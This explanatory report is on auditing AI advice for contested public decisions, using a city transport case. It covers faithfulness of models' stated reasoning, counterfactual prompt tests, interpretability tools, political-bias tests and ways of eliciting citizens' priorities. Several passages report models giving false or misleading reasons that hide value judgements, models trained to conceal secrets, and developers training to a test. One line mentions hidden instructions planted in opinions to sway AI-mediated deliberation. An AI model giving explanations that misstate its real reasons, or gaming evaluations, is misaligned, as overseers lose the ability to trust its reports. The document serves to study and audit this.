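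About 32% of the models' specific objections were plainly false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. An auditor should therefore first check whether a stated reason is true. If a system rejects the bus lanes because "there are no air quality data", but the briefing gives them an air quality score of 0.6, the reason is false and needs no further testing. If the score really is missing, the auditor can add it in one run and, as a control, add an equally long sentence about the colour of the buses in another.

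### Whether visible reasoning is an explanation

Barez and colleagues conclude that a model's visible reasoning isn't enough to explain its answer without further checks. A language model does many calculations at once, and several may lead to the same answer, so a single line of argument is bound to leave some out. In one experiment they describe, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning, and the model still gave 12 as the square root of 144.

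They also think people rely too much on visible reasoning. They estimate that 21.7% of a sample of 1,000 papers about such reasoning built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that it was faithful. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that an incomplete explanation isn't necessarily false. They repeated the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the reasoning counted as unfaithful. When they replaced that reasoning with three dots, more than a fifth of the answers changed in many of the set-ups, so some of the "unfaithful" reasoning had helped produce the answer.

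They also asked the same questions repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was a data tag or a visual mark, extra attempts made little difference. This suggests that models often leave out the professor by chance or for brevity, while some other omissions are more systematic. A council that reads only one answer would probably miss a hint that is mentioned in just one of 16.

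Another approach is to ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave an observer a model's answer to one case and asked it to predict the model's answer to a similar case, first without the model's explanation and then with it. They measured the benefit as

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

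If an observer predicts 70% of answers correctly without the explanation and 76% with it, the explanation has removed 6 of the 30 percentage points of error, or 20%.

The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Five models, some of them among the 18, served as observers. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations carried some information. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones.

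However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men. The principle sounded neutral but didn't fit both choices, which suggests that the pedestrians' sex mattered. An audit is meant to find hidden value judgements like this one, which the explanation obscured.

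An explanation that helps on average can still fail on the contested case in front of the council, so it works better as a lead to test than as proof. For example, if the prompt includes the mayor's preference, the auditor should delete it and ask again, whether or not the system's reasoning mentions it.

Officials also invent reasons after the fact, so some people would object that this standard is too strict. Barez and colleagues answer that an investigator can cross-examine people using other evidence, such as official documents. In the humanities grants case, for example, the officials' priorities became explicit only under questioning. Questioning a language model produces more text whose reliability is just as uncertain, but an auditor can rerun the model with a changed question, which nobody can do with an official.

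A reason may also be a good argument even if it played no part in producing the recommendation. The council could read a model's case for the charge, check it and adopt it as its own. But it should also ask for an equally good case for the bus lanes, because value weights that nobody has examined may have determined which case the model wrote.

### A counterfactual test on the transport plans

Suppose the system with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives air quality as its reason for ranking the charge above the bus lanes. The charge does score higher on air quality, 0.8 to 0.6. To test the reason, the auditor lowers the charge's air quality score to 0.6, changing nothing else, then restores it and lowers the charge's travel score from 0.9 to 0.5 to match the bus lanes.

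| Version | Charge | Bus lanes | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.67 | 0.61 | Charge |
| Charge's air score lowered to 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.61 | Charge |
| Charge's travel score lowered to 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.61 | Bus lanes |

Travel time was therefore decisive. The charge's original lead of 0.06 consists of 0.20 from travel time and 0.04 from air quality, minus 0.18 for the effect on poor households. The stated reason, air quality, is partly true because it did help the charge, but the charge would have won without it.

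In the council's debate, a member might point out that the city is about to buy electric buses, which would give the bus lanes the same air score as the charge. Anyone who believed the stated reason would then expect the recommendation to change, but it wouldn't.

The result also depends on how far the auditor moves each score. Giving the two plans equal scores is a sensible starting point, because it tests whether the charge would still rank first without its advantage. A larger change might give a different result, since the bus lanes would rank first if the charge's air score fell below 0.5.

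Changing one score at a time can miss a factor's influence when another factor is enough to sustain the recommendation. With weights of 0.45 for travel time, 0.1 for poor households and 0.45 for air, the charge leads by 0.21. It still leads if it loses its advantage on travel time alone or on air alone, but falls behind if it loses both. An auditor who tried only single changes might conclude that neither criterion mattered.

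With a language model, the auditor also has to ask each version many times. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a paper on models' explanations of themselves, warns against treating a single run as definitive, because both the answer and the explanation can vary. Suppose a model's choices follow the logistic formula with coefficients of 5, 3 and 2. It picks the charge over the bus lanes 65% of the time with the original scores, 55% after the change to air and 20% after the change to travel. An auditor who asked only once before and once after the change to air would have a 29% chance of seeing the model switch from the charge to the bus lanes, and could then wrongly conclude that air quality was decisive.

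Thirty answers to each version would usually be enough to detect the fall from 65% to 20%. To have a good chance of detecting the fall from 65% to 55%, the auditor would need about 370 answers to each.

### Letting a program choose the edits

It is easy to decide what to change when there are three criteria, but a real briefing may run to many pages, and a single phrase could tip the recommendation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) present CHIVE, a program that searches for such phrases, in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They released it in August 2026 through a research programme at Anthropic.

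CHIVE runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts and collects 30 answers to each. Another model, the investigator, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt, collecting new answers and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate model judges how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation of the behaviour. A whole investigation costs about $1 to $2.

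In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code would produce. The code called its two settings "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 answers. In another case, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the user had written "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy. The choice between "burden" and "cost" could make a similar difference in a briefing.

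Karvonen and colleagues expect many of CHIVE's written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they rely instead on the measured effect of each edit. An auditor would also have to change what CHIVE looks for, because a search for unexpected behaviour might miss a model that always uses a value of $67 a minute. The researchers expect that users can direct the search at other kinds of behaviour, and a city could direct it at cases where the recommended plan changes.

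### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model processes text by calculating long lists of numbers, called activations, for each word fragment. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools meant to turn these numbers into something people can understand. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into a small number of features, each with a label such as a topic or a tone.

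The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and asked how likely a particular edit was to change the behaviour. It made some predictions from the transcript alone and others after using one of the tools up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two main models studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

Similar tools had done well in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to conceal a secret and then tried to discover it. A planted secret is easier to find because it looks out of place. For example, a word the model was trained to conceal may appear in its activations even though nobody has mentioned it.

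A naturally occurring behaviour usually depends on something already in the prompt. In the transport case, a tool would probably show that the model represented air quality, travel time and poor households, all of which the auditor can already see in the question. The auditor needs to know which of them changed the recommendation, and the tools almost never show that. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

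An auditor who can rerun the model should therefore edit the prompt instead. Internal tools would be more useful where no clean edit exists, such as when checking whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. The negative result is discouraging for those cases too, but it doesn't prove the tools would fail there. Karvonen and colleagues limited the tools to reading activations, because changing activations would come close to running the experiment whose result the tools were meant to predict.

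Karvonen and colleagues also raise doubts about models' self-knowledge. They trained small models to predict how edits would change the models' own answers, and the predictions improved. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the changes just as well. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, interpreted the advantage of a model's own explanations as a sign of self-knowledge. Both results could hold, since the studies used different tasks and mostly different models, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a model has special insight into its own weights.

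### Political perspective inside the model

Researchers have had more success finding political perspective inside a model. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and looked for a pattern in its activations that separated the two parties' tweets. The pattern can be used to tell which of two tweets is Republican and which is Democratic about 94% of the time.

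Tam then strengthened the pattern toward the right or the left while the model completed sentences. The model wrote that Medicare for All, a public health insurance plan, would be "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed to the right, and called it more equitable and effective when pushed to the left. It also attributed invented quotations to real politicians. Removing the pattern made some answers neutral but left a slant in others, so political perspective probably isn't confined to a single pattern.

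Tam's *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares a model before and after it was trained to be an assistant. Across 84 prompts, the range of its scores on the political pattern shrank from about 1.75 to 0.40, and its answers became balanced. Tam concludes that training mostly disconnected the partisan material from the output without removing it, which may be why the model can still produce partisan text when someone pushes it. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers seven models and 14 languages, also reports shifting the political positions of more than one model, and in languages other than English, by changing parts of the models' internal activity.

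Internal scores can also mislead. After training, nearly all of Llama's scores fell on the Republican side of the pattern, although Tam found its answers balanced. An auditor who looked only at the activations would have reported a right-wing slant that Tam did not find in the answers.

### Swapping the political side

A paired-prompt test makes the same request from opposing political sides and compares the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated version with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. One prompt might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of a Democratic health policy, and the other for an essay in favour of a Republican one. A grading model checks whether the two answers are equally thorough, engaged and well supported. It separately records refusals and whether the answers acknowledge opposing views.

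In Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. When GPT-5 graded a sample, the two models agreed on 92% of the even-handedness ratings, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders' results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user asked.

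Swapping sides also works outside party politics. *Poli-Bias* (2026) swaps the countries in legally equivalent conflict scenarios. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs. The other models did so in at most 2.8%. A test limited to completed answers would have missed this difference.

A good score on paired prompts doesn't guarantee balance on other kinds of question. GPT-5 scored 89% on Anthropic's test, yet a later version, GPT-5.5, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers to the Washington Post's short questions. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes an OpenAI test that tries to get closer to ordinary use with realistic, open-ended questions. Developers can also train a model on pairs like those in the test, which makes a high score weaker evidence of how the model handles other requests.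 In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for example, researchers wrote 3,240 new pairs modelled on Anthropic's to make a model more even-handed.

Equal treatment of two sides also doesn't show that a model's weights are acceptable. A model could write equally thorough essays for the charge and for the bus lanes whether it values the minute at $24 or at $67.

The two sides may also share an assumption that a third group rejects. If both parties on the council care mainly about commuters, a model can treat the parties identically and still give almost no weight to poor households. Swapping the parties' names wouldn't reveal this, because the weight would be equally low in both versions.

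Some differences between paired answers are justified. If the evidence for one side's factual claim is much stronger, the model should write a more confident answer for that side. Forcing the two answers to match would make the model less accurate.

For the transport decision, an auditor could submit the same three plans twice, once as a left-wing council and once as a right-wing one. If the model uses $67 a minute both times, it hasn't adjusted its advice to the party asking, but the council would still have to decide whether a minute is worth $67.

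## Asking people for their priorities and testing the ranking against them

The council can ask residents what a minute off the average trip is worth to them. Value elicitation means getting people to state their priorities in a form that can be used to rank options.

Asking people how important each criterion is doesn't work as a way to set weights. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the British government's handbook on appraising spending, explains why with the example of a family buying a car. The family may care most about safety, but if all the cars on its list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it can't help the family choose.

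### Swing weighting

The supplement tells officials to use swing weighting instead. In the city's case, an analyst would first describe an imaginary plan at the bottom of all three scales. It saves no time, costs each poor household $200 a year and has the worst air quality on the scale. The resident picks the scale they would most like to move from bottom to top, and that swing scores 100. They then rate the other two swings against it, so a swing that matters half as much scores 50. Dividing each rating by the total of the three gives the weights.

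| | Travel time (0 to 10 minutes saved) | Poor households (−$200 to +$200 a year) | Air quality (worst to best) | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Charge, 0.67 to 0.61 |
| Second resident | 60 | 100 | 40 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | Bus lanes, 0.67 to 0.53 |

The analyst can then tell the first resident that a rating of 60 means the whole $400 swing for poor households matters as much as six minutes off the average trip, or about $67 a minute. The resident can change the rating if that sounds wrong.

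The ratings should change if the swings change. Suppose the analyst asks only about the range between the worst and best real plans, which is five to nine minutes saved, a loss of $120 to a gain of $120, and an air score of 0.1 to 0.8. A resident who still values a minute at $67 should now rate these swings 100, 90 and 70. Someone who repeats 100, 60 and 40 has raised the value of a minute to $100, probably without meaning to, and may be rating importance in general rather than these specific swings.

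The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) warns that people often give different numbers when asked again. They are much more consistent about order, so the guide suggests asking them to rank the swings before rating them. It also tells analysts to watch for the answer "it depends". For example, a resident who cares about air quality only if poor households don't lose money has priorities that a weighted sum can't represent.

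Some of the guide's advice fits contested decisions less well. It advises workshop facilitators to challenge "undue bias", such as views that come from personal aspirations instead of the organisation's aims. That is sensible when civil servants are choosing a computer system, but a tenant who objects to losing $120 a year is expressing one of the interests the council has to weigh. A facilitator who talked the tenant out of that objection would distort the result.

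### What an average hides

The two residents' weights average 0.4 for travel time, 0.4 for poor households and 0.2 for air. With these weights, the bus lanes win by 0.64 to 0.60. A report that gave only this result would rest on a value of $40 a minute, which neither resident holds, and would omit that one of them prefers the charge.

Averaging can also overrule a majority. The charge leads by 0.06 under the first resident's weights, while the bus lanes lead by 0.14 under the second's. If everyone in the city holds one of these two views, the charge comes out ahead under averaging only when more than 70% of people hold the first. If 60% do, the charge would win a vote, but the bus lanes would have the higher average score. The bus lanes' larger lead doesn't show that the second group has more at stake, because swing weighting doesn't establish that a point on one person's scale means as much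 as a point on another's.

The British supplement tells facilitators to seek consensus, record any disagreements that remain and test whether they affect the ranking. In its worked example, option A leads option C by 85 to 78.5. When the weights on four criteria change from 25, 50, 10 and 15 to 20, 60, 10 and 10, option C moves ahead by 83 to 82.5. (The example also contains a slip. Option C scores 40 on the first criterion in one table and 80 in the next. With 40, option A would win under both sets of weights, so the scores deserve a check as well.)

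### Testing every possible set of weights

An analyst can also start from the options and work out which weights would favour each one. This is useful when people can't agree on weights or don't want to state them. *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) introduced a method for this called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis. A computer draws thousands of sets of weights at random, ranks the options under each set and counts the results. If the scores are uncertain, it can draw those at random too.

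If all sets of weights are equally likely, the charge beats the bus lanes 55% of the time. *SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001) extended the method to count how often each option takes each place in the ranking, because an option that often comes first may rank low under other weights.

| Plan | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion charge | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| Bus lanes | 45% | 44% | 11% |
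| Wider road | 0% | 29% | 71% |

The charge comes first more often than the bus lanes, but it also comes last more often. A council looking for a compromise might therefore prefer the bus lanes. The wider road never comes first, but this result holds only for weighted sums, which can't represent every reasonable view.

The method also averages all the weights that put an option first, and the result is called the option's central weights. For the charge, these are 0.44 for travel time, 0.16 for poor households and 0.40 for air. For the bus lanes, they are 0.20, 0.55 and 0.25. By these weights, a typical supporter of the charge values a minute at about $113, and a typical supporter of the bus lanes values it at about $15. Council members can see which description is closer to their own view without stating any weights.

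The confidence factor is the probability that an option ranks first under its own central weights when the scores are uncertain. If the confidence factor is low, the city needs better forecasts before it can rely on the ranking.

These methods have helped Finnish planners make real decisions. Hokkanen, Lahdelma and Salminen (1999), in *A multiple criteria decision model*, compared options for developing Helsinki's cargo harbour by describing the typical weights that led to each option. Hokkanen, Lahdelma and colleagues (1998), in *Determining the implementation order of a general plan*, used a similar approach to help the municipality of Kirkkonummi decide which parts of its plan to carry out first.

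### Where the 55% comes from

The 55% depends on treating all sets of weights as equally likely, which is itself an assumption about whose priorities count. It is not the probability that the charge is the right choice or the share of residents who prefer it.

Even "equally likely" has more than one meaning. The 55% comes from spreading probability evenly over all sets of weights that add up to 1. An analyst could instead draw three random numbers between 0 and 1 and divide each by their total, which sounds just as neutral, but the charge then wins exactly 50% of the time.

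*New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Tervonen, 2007) points out that the choice of scales also affects the results. If each scale runs from the worst real plan to the best, the charge's share rises from 55% to 61%, even though the plans are the same. Adding a fourth plan with extreme effects could move the ends of the scales and change the share again.

Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, note that analysts usually assume every set of weights is equally probable, though this is "not necessarily true". They propose asking the decision-maker to compare a few options, finding a set of weights that fits the answers, and giving more probability to weights close to it. This is better than assuming equal probabilities, but it describes only one decision-maker's priorities.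 For a divided council, the analyst would have to repeat the process for each member or choose how to combine the members' priorities.

A conditional recommendation avoids the problem because it needs no probabilities. If the weight on poor households is below 0.25, the charge beats the bus lanes however the remaining weight is divided between travel time and air quality. If it is above 0.4, the bus lanes win. Between 0.25 and 0.4, the answer depends on the weight given to air quality, with more weight favouring the bus lanes. Anyone who accepts the scores and the weighted sum can see where their own priorities fall among these three cases.

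The same arithmetic shows how far each resident's rating would have to move to change the result. The first resident rated the swing for poor households at 60 and would have to raise it above 80 for the bus lanes to rank first. The second rated it at 100 and would have to lower it below about 53 for the charge to rank first. The second resident's choice is therefore much less likely to depend on how the analyst phrased the question.

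### Writing principles together

Consulting everyone with a stake in a decision can take years. In the early 2000s, people objected that the American system for allocating donated kidneys might discriminate against the elderly and ignore medical urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, a formula that weighs ten variables replaced it, and doctors and patient groups widely praised the change. The process took 20 years, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have since tried several faster ways to collect a group's priorities, some meant for training AI models directly.

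Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other that agreed. A statement scores 0.57 if 95% of one group and 60% of the other agree, and 0.64 if 80% of both agree. The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees.

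The researchers then trained two models that differed only in whether they used the public's principles or Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the two sets of principles overlapped, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The model with the public's principles showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories tested and did about as well in maths and language. Its answers to political survey questions were slightly less like those of every American political group, probably because it declined to answer more often.

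This method is good at finding what nearly everyone accepts, but contested decisions depend on what people disagree about. A statement that poor households' money should count for more than commuters' time would probably miss the cut-off. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. A city using such a model would therefore still get default priorities that nobody had voted on.

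*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that principles chosen by most participants would govern the model even for users who rejected them. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) suggests marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that the document records lasting disagreement. In the city, "Consider the effect on poor households" might be settled, while the value of a minute would be contested. A model could then have a standing instruction to give conditional advice on anything marked contested.

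### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to find the values behind people's positions. They recruited a representative sample of 500 Americans and gave them three deliberately divisive questions that someone might put to a chatbot, including one about abortion. A chatbot then interviewed each participant about what should matter in the answer and wrote the result on a "values card". On one card, what mattered was whether the reply could help the person find people with more wisdom and life experience.

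Participants then compared pairs of cards and chose the wiser value for that situation. These judgements link the cards into a "moral graph", in which the values that people consider wisest rank highest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although nobody had labelled these women as experts. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value had not ranked highest.

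That is impressive agreement on a subject as divisive as abortion, but the participants were judging how a chatbot should talk to one person, which is easier to agree on than a law. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that their method is less suitable for conflicts in which one side must lose. The congestion charge is partly a conflict of this kind, because poor households lose money and commuters gain time. People could agree that fairness to the poor is the wiser value and still disagree about how much commuting time to give up for it.

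### AI-mediated deliberation

In 2024 Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine, a language-model system designed to find common ground in a small group. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the study involved 5,734 UK residents.

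Up to five people each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts several possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes. The group members rank the leading drafts, criticise the winner, and choose between it and a revised version.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators more than 56% of the time, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were less divided afterwards. Majority and minority opinions influenced the first statements roughly in proportion to how many people held them, but the revised statements gave extra weight to minority views.

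Choosing a rule for combining the predicted rankings is a value judgement, as Tessler and colleagues make clear. An earlier version of the system was tested with a rule that counted everyone's preferences equally and one that considered only the person who disliked a statement most. An operator could also adjust the rule to give minorities' preferences more weight. An auditor should therefore ask which rule the system used and who chose it.

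*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also describes Volpe's criticism that Habermas never argued for steering discussion towards consensus. In the transport dispute, both residents might endorse "the city should cut traffic without making poor households worse off". That sentence doesn't rank the charge against the bus lanes, although it could lead the council to consider the charge with a rebate. *Habermolt* (2026) explains that Polis, the voting platform that Huang and colleagues adapted, maps the groups into which opinions fall instead of producing one agreed statement. The map is more useful to a council that has to choose.

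Nobody yet knows how well the Habermas Machine would work for a whole city. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then repeating the process with groups of tables. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. But if 100 residents share an objection and each sits at a different table, every table's statement might omit or weaken it. Tessler and colleagues also warn that statements written to please a very large group could be short and bland.

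Reading, writing and returning for another round take time, so some researchers want software to do some of this for participants. *Habermolt* proposes that people delegate deliberation to AI representatives. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested whether models can predict which policies people prefer. Brazilian volunteers had chosen between pairs of policies from the two main presidential programmes of 2022. Models trained on some of these choices predicted the remaining choices better than a rule that assumed everyone backs their own side's proposals.

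Such predictions could help a city estimate opinion on questions it hasn't asked. But they are a weak basis for choosing weights, because a resident can't correct an answer they never saw. They are also open to manipulation. Gudiño-Rosero examined attacks on AI-mediated deliberation in which someone hides instructions in a written opinion to amplify one view or suppress another.

### Scoring models against a panel of citizens

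Frazier and Reddie (2026) want to use public deliberation to choose between AI models. They point out in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* that the American government doesn't measure how a model's reasoning compares with the public's. In July they proposed a measure called public reasoning fidelity.

A committee of specialists and members of the public would write hypothetical cases for one area of government, such as policing or the courts, and compile the facts and competing arguments. A lottery would select a panel of citizens who mirror the relevant population. The panel would study the material, decide each case and explain its reasons. AI models would receive the same material and score well if they reached similar outcomes for similar reasons. Agencies would give high-scoring models a significant preference when buying AI for that area.

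Frazier and Reddie take reasons into account because a government's explanations affect later decisions. Suppose a panel picks the charge because it saves time, and a model recommends it because it cleans the air. Their choices match now but would differ once the city bought electric buses.

Congress would create a Commission on Public AI Use inside the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to run the tests. To protect it from capture, the law would limit either party to a bare majority of seats, give members staggered six-year terms and allow their removal only for cause. The design is based on the commission that writes federal sentencing guidelines. The new commission would publish its findings and leave decisions to officials, who could conclude that a difference between a model's ranking and the public's priorities is justified.

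The essay describes a design but reports no trial of it, and Frazier and Reddie raise several objections to their own design. The measure rewards similarity, so a model would lose points for being right when the public is wrong. For example, a panel might believe that a wider road will stay fast, while a model predicts that new traffic will fill it. The committee can reduce this problem by putting the forecast in the record. But on technical subjects such as bank regulation, Frazier and Reddie concede that the score would partly measure agreement with the committee's framing. It would help to stipulate the facts in each case and score only how the panel and the model weigh them.

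Developers would also train for the test once sales depended on it. The committees would keep the cases sealed until the testing period so that developers couldn't memorise answers. But a developer could still hire its own panels and train a model to imitate how ordinary people argue, even where a better argument exists.

Another problem with scoring reasons is that the reasons a model writes may not be those that produced its answer. The commission could add counterfactual tests to compare how much weight the panel and the model actually give each consideration. For instance, it could vary the cost to poor households and check whether both switch plans at the same point.

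The hardest objection is that there is no single public view to match on subjects such as abortion, guns and immigration. Averaging the two sides produces a position that almost nobody holds, much like the $40 minute. For these subjects, Frazier and Reddie would instead test whether a model can present the competing lines of reasoning fairly. That is sensible, but it makes the original measure least applicable to the most disputed subjects. Someone also has to decide which subjects count as polarised. If 60 members of a panel of 100 choose the charge and 40 choose the bus lanes, a model that always recommends the charge matches the majority, but a conditional recommendation represents the whole panel better.

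### Do people have priorities to report?

All these methods assume that people already have priorities that a good procedure can bring out. Few residents have considered how many dollars for poor households a minute is worth, so they may make up an answer on the spot. Tervonen notes that different ways of eliciting weights usually produce different weights. Participants in the moral graph study said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, which suggests that the interview changed their views or helped to form them.

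This is a problem for anyone who treats the answers as measurements, but less of one for a council that wants considered judgements, since people also form their views when they talk to neighbours or sit on a jury. An answer passes the test if the person still endorses it after seeing what it implies. In swing weighting, the analyst can check this by reporting back the $67 and the winning plan, then asking again a week later.

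Wording is a more serious worry, because whoever writes the questions can push the answers in a chosen direction. Calling the $120 "a new cost to poor families" will probably produce a higher rating than calling it "33 cents a day". Huang and colleagues wrote 21 sample statements to get their participants started, but they doubt that these affected the result much, since 275 statements were eventually open to votes. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) asked people separately which of two sets of AI principles they preferred personally and which they preferred for the population as a whole. A careless survey would merge these questions, but a driver could want the wider road and still think that the city ought to build the bus lanes.

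Any wording will have some influence, but the council can use two wordings written by opposing sides and compare the results. If the first resident rates the swing for poor households at 55 under one wording and 70 under the other, the charge ranks first both times, so the wording doesn't affect that choice. If the ratings are 60 and 85, the council should report that the resident's view doesn't settle the question.

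### Who chooses the panel

If 60% of residents hold the first resident's view, an organiser who recruits mainly bus passengers can still get a panel that favours the bus lanes. Choosing the panel by lottery prevents this, because "no one can pack a lottery", as Frazier and Reddie put it. But a small panel can still misrepresent the city by chance. If 25 people are drawn at random, there is about a 15% chance that most of them hold the minority view. With 101 people, the chance is about 2%.

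Lotteries also select only from people who agree to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. Huang and colleagues screened out anyone who had never heard of generative AI, because an earlier trial had produced poor answers. A city that used a similar filter for a transport panel might exclude many older and poorer residents.

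Organisers can correct for known gaps with quotas. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) applies this idea to the people whose ratings train a language model, using selection by lot to make them resemble American adults. But a panel can match the city on age, sex and income and still contain too many drivers, so the quotas have to include the characteristics that divide people on the question. Choosing those takes some knowledge of the dispute.

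Someone also has to decide who is eligible for the lottery. For a model used in immigration cases, Frazier and Reddie want a panel that reflects the communities that appear before immigration courts, but many voters would argue that all citizens should have a say in immigration policy. In the city's case, the council has to decide before the draw whether to include the 60,000 drivers who live outside the city. Including them could change which plan the panel prefers.

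## What reviewers need to see and who can require it

A council may be unable to check an AI recommendation because nobody kept the prompt that produced it, even if the council knows what its residents think a minute is worth. Much of the evidence is lost when an official closes a chat window or a supplier replaces its model, so someone has to save it at the time and someone else needs the power to demand it.

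### The review file

For the city's transport decision, a reviewer would need these records:

- The exact question, the system prompt and any documents the software added. These show whose journeys counted, the baseline and the time horizon. They would also expose a supplier's standing instruction to favour cheap schemes.
- The options that officials considered and dropped, and who dropped them. If the congestion charge is missing because the mayor thinks voters hate it, that was a political choice.
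- The data and proxies. A reader can then notice that the road sensors counted vehicles instead of people.
- The model's name, version and settings, and the date. Suppliers sometimes change a model without clear notice, and a test of the new version is weak evidence about the old one's priorities.
- Every answer the model gave, including the ones nobody used.
- The results of any tests, including tests that found nothing. These show which trade-offs somebody checked and which they took on trust.
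- The official's own reasons for accepting or rejecting the advice, which show the value judgements the official added.

Reviewers need to see the unused answers because officials can choose which answer to present. Suppose the model picks the charge over the bus lanes 65% of the time. An official who prefers the bus lanes and asks five times has an 88% chance of getting at least one answer that recommends them. If the council sees only that answer, it will mistake the official's preference for the model's advice.

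A reviewer can learn more from the official's reasons if the official wrote some of them down before seeing the AI's advice. In *Algorithmic Government*, a paper for a New Zealand think tank, Henderson and Scrimgeour (2026) recommend that people record their own judgement before they see the AI's suggestion. The aim is to stop them from deferring to the AI, but the record also helps a reviewer. If an official wrote "bus lanes, because poor households can't afford the charge" in the morning and recommended the charge in the afternoon, the council knows to ask why the official changed position.

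AlgorithmWatch is working on a similar principle, that officials must show how they challenged or accepted the AI's choices. It also asks whether documentation changes behaviour or just creates paperwork. That is a fair worry, but software can save most of this file automatically, so officials would only have to write down which options were dropped and why. A bigger risk is that officials who dislike the record will switch to a chatbot on their own phones. Requiring the record only for advice on contested decisions would give them less reason to switch.

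Somebody also has to compare files across departments. If ten departments put similar questions to the same model, their matching answers may look like a consensus, and a reviewer who reads one file at a time can miss that they came from one source.

### A workable order for the tests

| Step | Access needed | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Read the question, the dropped options and any formula | The review file | Priorities the model acquired in training |
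| Rank the plans under the weights that people in the dispute hold | The scores and those people's weights | Whether the system used any of these weights |
| Repeat the question, then change one detail at a time | The same model version and system prompt | The influence of details nobody thought to change |
| Estimate the system's weights from invented choices | The same, plus hundreds of answers | Whether an odd weight is a value or a mistaken forecast, without further questions |
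| Examine the model's internal activity | The model's internal numbers | So far, which detail changed the recommendation |

Reviewers can complete the early steps without anything from the supplier, and the audit can end at the second step. If the charge ranked first under both council members' weights, they could stop there, at least for this decision. The members disagree, so they need to know which weights the advice relied on.

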